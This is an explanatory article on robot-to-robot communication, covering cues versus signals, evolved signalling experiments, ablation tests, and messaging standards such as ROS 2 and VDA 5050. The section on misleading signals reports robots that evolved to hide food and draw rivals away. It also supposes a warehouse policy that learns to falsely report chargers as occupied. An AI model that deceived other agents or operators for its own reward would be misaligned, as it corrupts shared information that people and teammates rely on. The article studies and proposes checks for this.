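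The follower reacts late because the force builds up only after the leader has moved, and the follower still has to plan a step. Nguyen and colleagues describe an analysis of a 54 kg robot following a leader at 0.1 metres per second, in which the follower had about 0.72 seconds to take its next step. In simulation, the follower began walking after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell. Wu (2015), in *Cooperative Object Transportation With Multiple Humanoid Robots*, therefore developed the synchronised method alongside the leader-follower one and tested both on physical robots.

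The force in the leader-follower experiment is a cue. The follower's response exists because of such forces, but the leader doesn't pull in order to inform the follower, and the designers wanted as little of this force as possible. A pull strong enough to topple the follower acts directly on its body, like a shove, rather than through what it senses.

A human leader can use the same force as a signal. In *H2-COMPACT* (2025), a humanoid carried a box with a person and got all its guidance from force sensors on its wrists, with no visual or verbal cues. A person who leans on the box to steer the robot is communicating with it, because she pushes to get a response and the robot is built to give one. The humanoid in *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) responds selectively. It tends to follow a small force at its hand but resists a continuous force on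 its torso.

The same push is communication when it comes from a person but not when it comes from a robot, which may seem odd. In *Compliant Control of Quadruped Robots for Assistive Load Carrying* (2025), a four-legged follower worked without modification when another robot replaced the human leader on the connecting rod. The leader's reasons for pushing hardly matter for keeping the follower upright, but they do matter when the follower gets into difficulty, because a person who is steering can notice that the robot has misread her and push differently. Nguyen and colleagues describe a later humanoid system whose leader kept to its plan even when the follower met an obstacle. They also point out that a leader may not be able to tell from the forces through a shared object that its partner is blocked.

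Training robots in pairs can make the case harder to judge. Pandit and colleagues found that policies trained only on single-robot pickup could already carry objects in teams to some extent. Those policies can't have learned to signal to a partner, because they had trained without one. Further training in pairs improved performance, and each robot's reward then depended partly on how well the shared object followed its commands. The robots might have learned to push in ways that helped the partner respond, which would be communication, or they might just have learned to withstand each other's disturbances. Either could explain the improvement, so telling them apart would require tests of the forces themselves.

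### Trails left for others

Ants lay trails of pheromone that other ants follow, and engineers have built robots that lay similar trails using heat or chemicals such as alcohol. Other robots can follow such a trail, or avoid it if the team is trying to cover every part of a floor.

These trails are communication, even though no robot is sending anything when the second one arrives. The first robot lays the trail to influence what others do, and the others are built to react to it. Biologists call coordination through changes to the environment stigmergy, a term Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 in his work on termites. But stigmergy is broader than communication. A delivery robot that follows wheel tracks other robots happened to leave in the dust is using a cue. A robot that marks the floor only to record where it has been is not communicating either, because no second party is involved.

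How long a trail lasts affects its safety. A heat trail fades quickly, so it can't mislead anyone for long. A chemical trail remains useful to robots that arrive much later, but it may lead them to a door that someone has since closed. Some trails are virtual. In a method that Richard Vaughan and colleagues published in 2002, robots share the coordinates of waypoints with their teammates. This is ordinary messaging, and it resembles an ant trail only in how the robots use the waypoints.

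### A skill copied overnight

When one humanoid robot learns to seat a difficult clip, its owner may want the whole fleet to be able to do it by morning. Nguyen and colleagues classify the spread of the skill as collaboration and the nightly update that delivers it as communication. The distinction is useful because delivering an update is different from learning from it.

The update is a message from a server to the installation software on each robot. It contains model parameters, the numbers inside the neural network. Installing them replaces the robot's policy with a copy of the updated one, so the server doesn't communicate with the policy itself. The policy receives an order, by contrast, as one input among several. If someone tells the robot to use the left aisle, the policy can still respond to an obstacle that the cameras show there. The robot that found the trick communicates with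 the others at most indirectly, since its recordings may go into training along with those of many other robots.

A skill can also arrive in a form that the receiving robot interprets. KinetIQ can save a robot's plan as a workflow and share it across the fleet. The reasoning layer can adapt the plan to what the robot sees, so sharing a workflow is communication in the full sense. An engineer can read through a workflow before releasing it, but can't tell what the robots will do from a list of changed parameters, so a harmful parameter update is harder to catch.

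### A glance at a wrench

Suppose a worker fitting a panel glances at a wrench, and the humanoid beside her follows her gaze, predicts that she will want the wrench, and holds it out. She didn't mean to communicate anything to the robot. Robots with some of the necessary abilities exist. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Leana Neuber and colleagues of technologies that let humanoids follow human gaze.

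Her glance is a cue, because she looked in order to find the wrench. The robot may have understood her perfectly, but she didn't communicate with it. Michael Tomasello and colleagues argued in 2007 that the whites of human eyes evolved to make gaze easier for others to follow, though other researchers dispute this. If Tomasello and colleagues are right, the visible white of the eye is a signal, but it doesn't follow that each glance is one, because people would still look at wrenches if nobody were watching.

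Whether the worker's glance counts as communication can change during a shift. Once she realises that the robot fetches whatever she looks at, she may start looking at things in order to get them, much as bared teeth became a threat display. She may also start to avoid looking at things she doesn't want. Until the robot can tell these cases apart, recording her glance as an instruction would be wrong, and holding the wrench out would be safer than putting it in her hand.

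### What a message log would leave out

In human conversation, there is usually a channel between the parties, and one party's signal affects the other, is shaped to do so, and is understood. In these borderline cases, some of these four properties occur without the others.

| Case | Channel | Affects the other party? | Shaped to do so? | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed-making humanoids | Light, through cameras | Probably | No evidence of it | Claimed, not tested |
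| KinetIQ's fleet layer and robots | Network | Yes | Yes | The robot reports the outcome |
| HRP-2 leader and follower | Carried object | Yes | No | Direction only, and late |
| Trail-laying robots | Floor | Once another robot finds the trail | Yes | If the trail is still valid |
| Model update | Network | Yes | Yes | Installed, not interpreted |
| Worker's glance | Light, through cameras | Yes | No | If the robot picks the right object |

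These distinctions matter for any rule about keeping records. If a regulator required companies to log every message between their robots so that investigators could reconstruct accidents, the log for KinetIQ would be detailed. Humanoid says its fleets already produce a history of events, assignments, failures and human interventions, which it plans to use to improve its workflows.

If Figure's account is right, a log of messages between the two robots in the bedroom would be empty. If one pulled hard on the comforter and its partner lost its balance and fell on someone, there would be no message to examine, even though the accident resulted from what one robot did and what the other saw or failed to see. Similarly, the HRP-2 follower's late start would show up in a log of the forces at its wrists and the times of its footsteps, but not in a log of the robots' messages.

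It would be better to record whatever the receiver acted on, including camera images, force readings and messages. This is a lot of data. One humanoid dataset that Nguyen and colleagues describe contains colour images, depth, laser, touch, inertial and joint readings, recorded 30 times a second. Companies could keep only the last few minutes and save them after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop, though a robot in a bedroom would still be storing video of somebody's home.

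Even complete recordings wouldn't show how the policy used them. Investigators would have to run the same version of the policy on the recorded images, then run it again with the partner edited out, and see whether the robot's movements changed. They would therefore need a copy of every version the company had installed, not just the installation dates.

A rule that covers only messages could also encourage companies to design robots that coordinate by watching each other instead of announcing their next move. Those robots would leave less to record, which would reduce paperwork, but people would lose the announcements, which are the easiest thing for them to check.

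## How robots begin to signal, and how to test for it

Two humanoids that train together to carry a beam might learn to signal to each other through it, but this would be hard to notice, because a push that informs the partner also moves the beam. Researchers who study how signalling begins therefore use much simpler robots. They give each robot a light or a radio pulse that means nothing at first, let the robots get better at a task, and see whether they start to use it. Researchers call signalling emergent communication when it arises from training or selection rather than from a designer's specification.

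The main robot experiments use artificial evolution. A program generates many control networks with random settings and scores each one on the task. It then copies the best networks with small random changes to make the next generation, and repeats the process many times. Nobody shows the robots what to do or what to signal.

### Blue lights near food and poison

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated 100 colonies of 10 robots in an arena 3 metres square, with a food source in one corner and a poison source in the opposite corner. Both glowed red, so a robot could see them from anywhere, but it could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

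Each robot could also, without penalty, switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Its controller was a tiny neural network with 10 inputs, 3 outputs and 30 connections. Two outputs drove the tracks and the third switched the light. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away.

The researchers tested four treatments, combining two kinds of colony with two ways of breeding. Colonies consisted of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and the program bred either from the best individual robots or from all the robots in the best colonies. Each treatment ran 20 times for 500 generations, starting each time from new random networks. For comparison, the researchers also evolved 20 lines per treatment with the blue lights disabled throughout.

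When the robots were identical and whole colonies were selected, signalling evolved in all 20 lines, but in two opposite forms. In 12 lines the robots lit up near the food and were attracted to blue light. In the other 8 they lit up near the poison, and in 7 of those they avoided blue light. So the signals and the responses to them usually evolved to match, as in a signalling game, although nobody had specified what blue should mean.

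Lines that marked poison scored 197.0 on average, about 24% less than the 259.6 scored by lines that marked food. The researchers think marking food worked better because a robot can keep its light on for as long as it feeds, and because the blue light stays visible when feeding robots block the food's red glow.

Signalling also raised scores for identical robots selected individually and for unrelated robots selected by colony, compared with the lines that had no working lights. Signalling lowered the scores of unrelated robots selected individually, whose lights were misleading.

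The researchers loaded evolved networks into physical robots as well and saw the same behaviour. Their scores, however, all come from simulation.

### When a robot already knows the way

In Floreano and colleagues' arena, a blue light could give a robot information about something it couldn't see from a distance. If the robot already has that information, there should be little reason for signalling to evolve. In the October preprint *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) tried to test this directly with two simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots.

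The two e-pucks had 60 seconds in an arena 1 metre square to find a circle of food that they could detect only by driving over it. About 15 times a second, each robot either sent a pulse or stayed silent. The pulse had no content, so the other robot could learn at most that its partner had sent one and, from its strength and direction, where the partner was. A team's score was the share of the episode that its robots spent on the food, and they got no points for signalling or for approaching each other. Both robots had the same genome and shared the team's score, the most favourable conditions in the earlier study.

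When Montes-Gonzalez added a compass that pointed to the food, the robots drove almost straight there and scored 0.928. They had nearly stopped sending pulses by generation 65 and stopped completely by generation 90.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one run had a compass. One of the three runs without a compass in the same arena also ended up silent, so the compass run could easily have ended up silent by chance. The high score is more persuasive, because the robots still had to travel to the food and a signal could hardly have got them there much faster.

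In a companion study, *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026), robots also sensed the direction of the food, but this time the score rewarded signalling and a fixed rule made a robot at the food signal 90% of the time. Over 500 episodes, one robot succeeded 49.8% of the time with the signal on and 49.0% with it off, while the other succeeded 71.2% and 73.4% of the time, respectively. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The signal did have an effect, mainly in helping stuck robots get free, although the rewards for signalling and for approaching a signalling partner didn't depend on whether a robot was stuck. Designers who force robots to signal therefore can't assume that the signal will do what they intended.

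### Switching the signal off and scrambling it

When the robots had no compass, the three runs in the small arena reached nearly the same score in different ways. In one run, a robot sent pulses when it was on the food and almost never elsewhere. Biologists and philosophers would call this a referential signal, since it stands for something in the world. In another run, the robots didn't signal at all. In the third, they sent pulses nearly all the time, with some interruptions while they were on the food.

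An observer who looked only at the scores couldn't tell these teams apart. To find out which of them used the signal, Montes-Gonzalez ran an ablation test, which means disabling or corrupting one part of a system to see what changes. He took the best controller from each run and put it through the same 100 new episodes in three versions:

1. The signal works as it did during evolution.
2. The signal is disabled, so no pulses arrive.
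3. The pulses arrive when they should, but from a random direction.

| Team | Normal | Disabled | Direction scrambled | Sends pulses on food | Sends pulses off food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential signal (run 1) | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| No signal (run 2) | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beacon (run 3) | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 | 82.5% | 99.8% |

The silent team serves as a check on the test itself. Its scores should barely change, and they differ by at most 0.008.

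For the team with the referential signal, disabling the pulses reduced each robot's time on the food by about 7.7 seconds, and the share of episodes in which both robots reached the food fell from 86% to 53%. Scrambling the direction of the pulses reduced the time on the food even more. This makes sense if the receiver heads towards the pulse. Without a pulse it searches alone, but a pulse from the wrong direction sends it the wrong way. So a false message can be worse than none, at least for a receiver whose partner's signals have always been reliable before.

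The beacon team is harder to interpret. Disabling the signal cut its score by 83%, which seems to show that it relied on the signal far more than the other team did. But its robots had evolved while receiving pulses almost continuously, and a neural network can come to depend on a constant input that tells it nothing. Suppose the speed of a wheel depends on

$$0.8\,r - 0.3$$

where $r$ is 1 when a pulse arrives and 0 when it doesn't. As long as pulses keep arriving, the result is 0.5 and the wheel turns forwards. If someone disables the signal, the result is −0.3 and the wheel turns backwards. The robot has lost no information about the food or its partner, yet its driving falls apart. These numbers are invented, but evolution could produce something similar, because only the sum affects behaviour while $r$ stays at 1.

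The scrambled version largely avoids this problem because the pulses still arrive. The beacon team's score fell to 0.203, which is good evidence that its robots used the direction. Montes-Gonzalez therefore warns against interpreting the disabled version alone.

Scrambling the directions also biases the test. If the direction changes with each pulse, a robot that steers towards its partner gets a new heading 15 times a second, which probably disrupts it more than having no direction at all. A gentler test would replay the directions from a different episode, which would change as smoothly as real ones but be wrong for the current episode.

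Comparing the signalling teams with the silent team shows how much they gained from having a signal, which these versions do not. The silent team scored 0.574 and the signalling teams scored 0.588 and 0.600, with no significant difference. The signalling teams had come to depend on a signal that gave them no clear advantage in this arena. If the radio failed, the silent team would perform as before, the referential team would lose about a fifth of its score, and the beacon team would be nearly useless. A company that tested its robots only with a working network would not discover these differences.

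### Estimating how much the signal reveals

The emission rates in the table allow a rough estimate of the mutual information between sending a pulse and being on the food. Montes-Gonzalez did not calculate it, and the following figures are only an approximation from his published numbers. Let $f$ be the share of time a robot spends on the food, which is the team's score. Let $e_1$ be the chance that it sends a pulse at any moment on the food, and $e_0$ the chance that it does so elsewhere. With

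$$h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the mutual information is

$$I = h\big(f e_1 + (1-f)e_0\big) - f\,h(e_1) - (1-f)\,h(e_0)$$

For the referential team, $f = 0.588$, $e_1 = 0.963$ and $e_0 = 0.013$. A robot therefore sends pulses 57.2% of the time, and

$$I \approx 0.985 - 0.176 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

For the beacon team, $f = 0.600$, $e_1 = 0.825$ and $e_0 = 0.998$. A robot sends pulses 89.4% of the time, and

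$$I \approx 0.487 - 0.410 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect signal would carry just under 1 bit in either case. The estimate treats all moments alike and pools the two robots. It also combines scores from 100 episodes with emission rates from 30, so the second decimal place isn't very reliable, but the difference between the teams is large.

The calculation covers only whether a pulse occurs, not the direction it comes from. That direction shows a robot where its partner is, whether or not the partner has found food, which partly explains how the beacon robots can depend on a signal that reveals so little about food. By the same approximation, a beacon robot that is sending pulses is on the food about 55% of the time, so heading towards it is a reasonable choice in a small arena.

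Silence is much more informative, because when a beacon robot stops sending, it is on the food about 99% of the time. But its partner can't sense the direction of a silent robot, so the partner would have to remember where the last pulse came from. The network has a memory and could do this, though Montes-Gonzalez didn't test whether it does.

Following a partner is a worse strategy when the partner usually hasn't found the food either. Montes-Gonzalez evolved three more teams in an arena 1.5 metres square, with 90-second episodes, and again got one of each type. The referential team scored 0.551, the silent team 0.387 and the beacon team 0.229. When a robot in this beacon team sent pulses, it was on the food only about 19% of the time, by the same approximation as before.

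He also moved the original three teams into the larger arena without further evolution. The referential team lost 5% of its score, the beacon team 23% and the silent team 36%. The referential team did best in both tests, but the order of the other two changed, although the paper describes it as the same. The beacon team did better than the silent team when both were moved from the small arena, but worse when both had evolved in the large one. With so few runs, it's too early to say whether a beacon is better or worse than silence.

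### Sending and listening are different things

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening, because mutual information doesn't show whether anyone responds to a signal. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A receiver shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour.

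Lowe and colleagues found that signalling can persist when nobody listens, though they studied software agents, not robots. Two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and then each chose an action. After training, an agent's messages revealed something about what it was going to do, as if it were announcing its plans. The researchers then trained new agents, replacing their messages with random ones before delivery. The recipients could learn nothing from the random messages, but the link between what an agent sent and what it did was about as strong as before. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with real ones.

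The link arose by accident because the same internal layers fed both the action and the message, so differences between actions also showed up in the messages. When the researchers used separate networks for acting and sending, the figure fell to 0.028. Many robot controllers also share layers between outputs, so a correlation between a robot's light and its next move could be a by-product, like the noise of its motors.

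A test of whether a receiver uses a message has to change the message and keep everything else the same. Lowe and colleagues do this with a measure they call the causal influence of communication. They put the receiver in a given situation, try each possible message, and measure how much its choice of action changes. In about 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message made almost no difference. The receivers could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table as from the message, so they had little need for the messages.

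Floreano and colleagues had used a physical equivalent of this test. They placed a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary robot whose blue light was on, waited ten time steps, and checked whether the first robot had moved closer or further away. They measured sending separately, by subtracting how often robots lit up near poison from how often they lit up near food. They also evolved lines of robots with disabled lights, which fits the advice of Lowe and colleagues to measure a channel's benefit by training from scratch without it. Removing the channel after training gives the network inputs that it was never trained on.

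Informative signals don't guarantee a benefit, even when receivers respond to them. In one of Montes-Gonzalez's variants, built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles competed with the evolved network for control of the robot. The robots sent pulses 97.1% of the time on the food and 16.4% of the time elsewhere, or roughly 0.42 bits by the formula above. Scrambling the signal's direction lowered the score from 0.257 to 0.195, so the receivers were responding to the direction. But disabling the signal gave 0.268, no worse than normal. The reflexes took over about a third of the time, disrupted the search for food, and treated the partner as an obstacle. The robots were on the food together only 4.9% of the time, so a good signal was of little use to them.

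Measures published in 2026 try to establish more exactly what a message contributes:

- *Whether messages are consistent and the channel helps.* *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied three simulated agents hunting prey on a grid. Messages that agents sent on first seeing the prey resembled each other more than other messages did, which is evidence of signalling. The measure of listening was the extra reward with communication on. This shows that the channel helped, but not which part of a message did the work.
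- *Whether the receiver lacked the information.* *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) counts a mention of an object as new if the receiver hasn't seen that object. This would catch a robot that describes what its partner is looking at. But it ignores what the partner has already heard, so a sender could repeat the same fact ten times and get credit each time.
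- *Whether this particular message helped.* Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, swap in a message that the same sender produced for a different problem.

The last of these is the most useful for robots, although Zhang and Emu tested language models without bodies. Their agents pass each other lists of internal numbers instead of text. The swapped message has the right format and roughly the right length, so the receiver doesn't face the unfamiliar input that makes a disabled signal hard to interpret. The total effect of the channel then splits into two parts:

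$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{swapped}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{swapped}})$$

Here $U$ is the receiver's average score with the real message, no message or a swapped one. With the smaller of two models on a set of arithmetic problems, receiving a message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 percentage points, and replacing that message with the right one raised it by 5.17. These effects nearly cancelled, so turning the channel on lowered accuracy by only 1.00 point. An engineer who compared only "on" and "off" would have wrongly concluded that the receiver ignored the channel.

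Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. In the arithmetic test, this worked about as well as receiving a message from the other agent. A similar test for robots would give the receiver a little more time or a better sensor instead of a partner's message. If the receiver did just as well, the message would have replaced something the robot could do alone, and doing it alone would usually be safer.

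### Why signalling may never start

No signal evolved in the silent team in Montes-Gonzalez's large arena, although one would have helped. Its robots spent about 15 seconds less on the food per 90-second episode than those with the referential signal. The silent robots had identical genomes and a common score, so they had no reason to withhold information from each other.

This is the chicken-and-egg problem of signals and responses again, and a small calculation shows how it arises. Let $a$ be how reliably the sender marks food, $r$ how reliably the receiver follows, and $B$ the benefit when both work. The gain from signalling is then about

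$$G = B\,a\,r$$

If no receiver follows, then $r = 0$, and better signalling leaves $G$ at zero. If no sender marks food, a greater readiness to follow also gains nothing. Selection therefore favours neither change on its own. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* makes the same point about robot swarms and adds that a signal or response without its counterpart can be harmful, in which case selection removes it.

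Signalling can therefore begin only if the action or the response already exists for some other reason. Blythe and Scott-Phillips found that it begins less reliably when the response comes first. Agents that already follow lights do worse if the lights are unreliable, and then they lose the habit. When the action comes first, receivers have something real to learn from.

Ordinary behaviour can provide that action. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, foraging agents returned to a nest at different times and stayed for different periods, which happened to reveal where food was. Other agents evolved to use this timing, and selection then turned it into a signal that looked deliberate. The agents could also have varied the strength of a signal, but that required sender and receiver to change together, and it never evolved when timing was available.

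Signaling can also start from random networks, since a robot with random settings will often have its light on for no reason. This may be why most of the robot teams communicated at all. It also means that the outcome depends a lot on chance, which would explain why identical conditions produced a referential signal in one run and no signal in another.

Because signalling and responding depend on each other, a poor convention can persist once signalling has started. None of Floreano and colleagues' lines with identical robots and colony selection changed convention in the last 200 generations, although those that marked poison would have scored higher by marking food. A robot that switched alone would have sent its colony the wrong way. The poison-marking robots in these lines lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected poison. In the other two cooperative treatments, robots that marked poison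 did so only 18.3% and 24.0% of the time, and four lines switched to marking food, presumably because a colony loses less by abandoning a signal it rarely uses.

Engineers can escape this trap by updating senders and receivers at the same time. If they update a fleet in stages, some robots will send signals under one convention to partners that respond under another until the last robot has the update.

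### How misleading signals evolve

All this assumes that sender and receiver do well or badly together. In Floreano and colleagues' remaining treatment, ten unrelated robots shared an arena and the program bred from the highest-scoring individuals. Since only eight robots could feed at once, a robot gained when others stayed away. These robots evolved to light up far from the food, and their colonies scored lower than colonies that had evolved without working lights. The robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of the 20 lines.

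It's odd that the robots kept following lights that led them away from food. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) investigated why in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using nearly the same set-up. They first made each robot's light come on at random half the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, which concentrated the blue light near the food. The light had become a cue to food, even though it came on at random, and within ten generations the robots were following it.

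Then the researchers let the use of the light evolve. To measure how much it gave away, they divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. If $H$ is the entropy of that distribution and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, the information about food is

$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

which is 0 if blue light reveals nothing about the direction of food and 1 if it reveals the direction exactly. The figure rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, as robots crowded around the food with their lights on at random. After that, robots that kept dark at the food had less competition and left more copies. By about generation 50, robots were much less likely to light up at the food than elsewhere, and most of the information had gone.

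The information in the lights never disappeared completely. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between senders and receivers. When the lights reveal a lot, many robots follow them, which puts a robot that lights up at the food at a disadvantage. As the lights reveal less, fewer robots follow them and the disadvantage shrinks, so selection against lighting up at the food weakens until random mutation balances it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up at the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. Receivers also varied, and about a third avoided blue light.

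The two papers describe largely the same behaviour, one as deception and the other as suppression. Robots that turn off their lights at the food and light up elsewhere both hide the food and draw others away from it. The second study helps explain why the deception lasted. So many robots gathered at the food that even their occasional lights made blue a slightly better guide to it than no cue. These informative lights sustained the response to blue, so the misleading lights kept working too, much as harmless hoverflies benefit from birds' experience with the wasps they resemble.

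The robots could not have intended this, because a network with about 30 connections can't represent what another robot believes, let alone plan to change it. The behavior arose from a light that others had learned to follow, a resource too small for everyone, and a scoring rule that rewarded each robot for its own share. Similar conditions could easily occur in a warehouse. Suppose ten robots share eight chargers, report which ones are free, and are each rewarded in training for the number of deliveries they make themselves. A policy that sometimes reports a free charger as occupied would get its robot back to work sooner, so training would reinforce the false reports even though nobody asked for them.

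Rewarding the fleet as a whole would remove much of that pressure and is probably the simplest precaution, but it can't help when the robots belong to competing firms. Running the same policy on every robot may protect less than the experiments suggest. Floreano and colleagues' identical robots cooperated even when the program scored them individually, but each genome's success depended on how its copies did. A training method that rewards each robot for its own actions could still teach all the copies to mislead one another.

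Engineers could check for misleading signals without deciding what a robot intends. They would train a second group of robots with the channel disabled from the start, as Floreano and colleagues did, and compare how well the two groups perform. If robots in the first group respond to each other's messages but the second group does better, the messages are probably misleading. Engineers who read only a log of normal operation might find nothing wrong with any single message.

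## How robots send messages to each other

Engineers who build robot fleets usually decide in advance what a message can contain and what each part means, rather than letting signals evolve. If a robot sends coordinates and a time, the receiver has almost nothing to work out. But if it sends "I'll take the left side", the receiver has to work out whose left is meant, the left side of what, and when.

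### Following one position message

Many robots exchange data through ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. It is a free collection of software libraries rather than an operating system in the usual sense. Programs publish messages on named topics, and other programs subscribe to the topics they need. The publishing program doesn't need a list of its subscribers. ROS 2 usually delivers the messages through DDS, an industrial standard for this kind of exchange.

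Suppose two wheeled delivery robots, A and B, share a warehouse, and B needs to know where A is.

1. A estimates its position from its laser scanner and wheels. It fills in a standard message with three coordinates, four numbers for its orientation, the time of the measurement, and the name of the coordinate frame, meaning the origin and axes that the coordinates refer to.
2. A publishes the message on a topic with a name such as "robot_a/pose".
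3. The middleware, which is the software that connects the programs, has already compared A's topic name, message type and delivery settings with those B asked for. If they are compatible, it sends the message over the network.
4. The message waits in a queue on B until B's route planner reads it.
5. B converts the position into its own coordinates and plans around A.

The message is about 80 bytes, so sending ten a second takes less than a kilobyte per second. A longer standard message adds A's velocity and the uncertainty of each estimate. It is about 700 bytes, mostly for the uncertainty.

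The delivery settings can matter as much as the content. With "reliable" delivery, the middleware resends lost messages, and with "best effort" it doesn't. Best effort is usually better for positions, because a newer position will be available before a resent one arrives. A report that a pallet is blocking an aisle should be reliable, and the middleware should keep it for robots that join later. If B requires reliable delivery and A offers only best effort, the middleware doesn't connect them. ROS 2 logs a warning, but both robots keep driving and B never receives A's position. The queue holds ten messages by default, so a slow planner that receives ten a second may be acting on a position that is a second old.

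The timestamp lets B correct for some of the delay. If A was at $x_0$ and moving at velocity $v_0$ at time $t_0$, B can estimate its position at time $t$ as

$$\hat{x}(t) = x_0 + v_0\,(t - t_0)$$

If A accelerates or brakes by at most $a$, this estimate is wrong by at most $\tfrac12 a (t-t_0)^2$. At 1.5 metres per second, A travels 45 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. If $a$ is 1 metre per second squared, the corrected estimate is off by no more than 4.5 centimetres. But the correction assumes that the robots' clocks agree. A difference of a tenth of a second between them would add 15 centimetres of error.

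When robots misunderstand each other, the cause is usually the coordinate frame. Robots A and B may each call their own map "map" even though the two maps start from different corners of the building. B will then read A's coordinates correctly but put A in the wrong aisle. Nguyen and colleagues point out that multi-robot systems often treat a robot as a point, a disc or a fixed outline, while the space a humanoid occupies changes as it swings a leg or reaches out an arm. An accurate position message can therefore leave out where A's arm is, even when B is about to hit it.

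On a good local network, messages usually arrive in milliseconds, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the delay in ROS 2 varies with the version of DDS, the size of the message and the configuration. When robots relay each other's data and keep moving in and out of range, DDS also produces a lot of extra traffic to keep track of which robots are present. Zenoh, an alternative to DDS, produces less of this traffic.

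### Choosing what to send

Sending what a robot sees takes far more data than sending its position. A single uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up as much space as about 12,000 of A's position messages. Even a list of 256 numbers from a robot's sensors, sent every 6.67 milliseconds, needs about 1.3 megabits a second. Nguyen and colleagues note that this is close to the most that one wireless mesh of relaying robots could carry in a test.

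Researchers have therefore looked for ways to send less data. In a method called STAR, the sender transmits only some patches of the scene in each frame, and the receiver fills in the rest from earlier frames. Another method sends outlines, a few points in space and a table of objects, but it sends them only when something happens, such as when a new target appears. This saves a lot of data, but a robot that sends nothing may have nothing to report or may have lost its connection. Sending a short "still here" message at regular intervals solves this problem and uses little data.

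If all the robots in a search update a shared map at the same moment, it also goes out of date for all of them at once, and several may set off for the same unexplored corner. One method that Nguyen and colleagues describe staggers the broadcasts without changing how often each robot sends them.

Other methods train networks to choose who sends and who listens. In SchedNet, each agent learns how important its message is, and only the few agents with the most important messages transmit. In TarMAC, each message has 16 numbers that indicate whom it is relevant to and 32 numbers of content. Each receiver compares the first 16 with what it currently needs. HetNet cut the data per round about 200-fold by using binary messages, but its performance fell sharply when noise increased with distance, as noise would between real robots that drive apart.

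According to Nguyen and colleagues, nobody has tested these selective and learned methods on humanoids. Researchers tested SchedNet and TarMAC on abstract agents. None of the methods sends information about which foot is on the ground or where the next step will land, which is probably the information a humanoid's partner would need most.

### Fleets with robots from several makers

Two robots that run ROS 2 may still use different message definitions, and outsiders can't access the internal messages of many commercial robots. A warehouse that buys carts from one company and forklifts from another therefore needs a common interface.

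In Europe, the best-known standard for fleets of driverless vehicles is VDA 5050, which the German Association of the Automotive Industry publishes with the machine builders' association VDMA. Each vehicle exchanges messages with a central fleet controller, not with other vehicles. The messages are structured text, usually several hundred bytes to a few kilobytes long. The controller sends an order as a series of points and the stretches between them. The vehicle may drive the part of the route that the controller has released, called the "base". The rest, called the "horizon", shows where the vehicle will probably go next.

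Suppose a forklift's route leads through points 1 to 5, and a cart is still in the aisle between points 3 and 4. The controller releases points 1 to 3 and leaves 4 and 5 in the horizon, the part of the route that is planned but not yet released. The forklift can plan a smooth approach to the aisle, but it has to stop at point 3 unless an update releases more of the route. The controller sends that update when the cart reports that it has left the aisle. The typical mistake would be for a vehicle to treat the horizon as permission to keep driving.

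Vehicles report back when something relevant happens, such as reaching a point, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. A forklift moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 45 metres between reports, so the controller avoids collisions mainly by deciding which stretches of route to release. An optional channel sends positions more often, but it is meant for displays.

MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, published a different kind of standard in 2021, which covers reports but not commands. A robot identifies itself and then regularly reports its position, speed, battery level and state, such as "navigating" or "waiting for a human". It can also report its destinations and its predicted path for roughly the next ten seconds, with a time for each point.

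A robot's position alone doesn't show whether it has parked beside an aisle or is about to pull out. This was less of a problem when vehicles followed fixed tracks, because the controller had planned every route. Newer robots choose their own way around obstacles, so they have to send the controller their planned paths. Drafts of a third version of VDA 5050 add ways to do this.

A predicted path is a forecast, but it is easily mistaken for a promise. A cart may accurately report its plan to clear the aisle in eight seconds, then stop for a pedestrian. A forklift from another company should use the forecast to plan its approach, but should enter only once the aisle is clear or the controller has released it. Both standards can carry the data for this, but neither can ensure that the two companies' engineers interpret the same field in the same way.

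### Two robots meet in a corridor

Plans have a big advantage over positions because a robot can receive them before it needs them. Nguyen and colleagues describe two NAO robots, small humanoids, that carried a stretcher together. The leader sent the follower commands, each with a time to carry it out, and both robots then moved by their own clocks. A command scheduled for two seconds from now can be delayed by a second without causing harm. The method depends on synchronised clocks and a plan that stays valid, and the researchers didn't measure the network delay.

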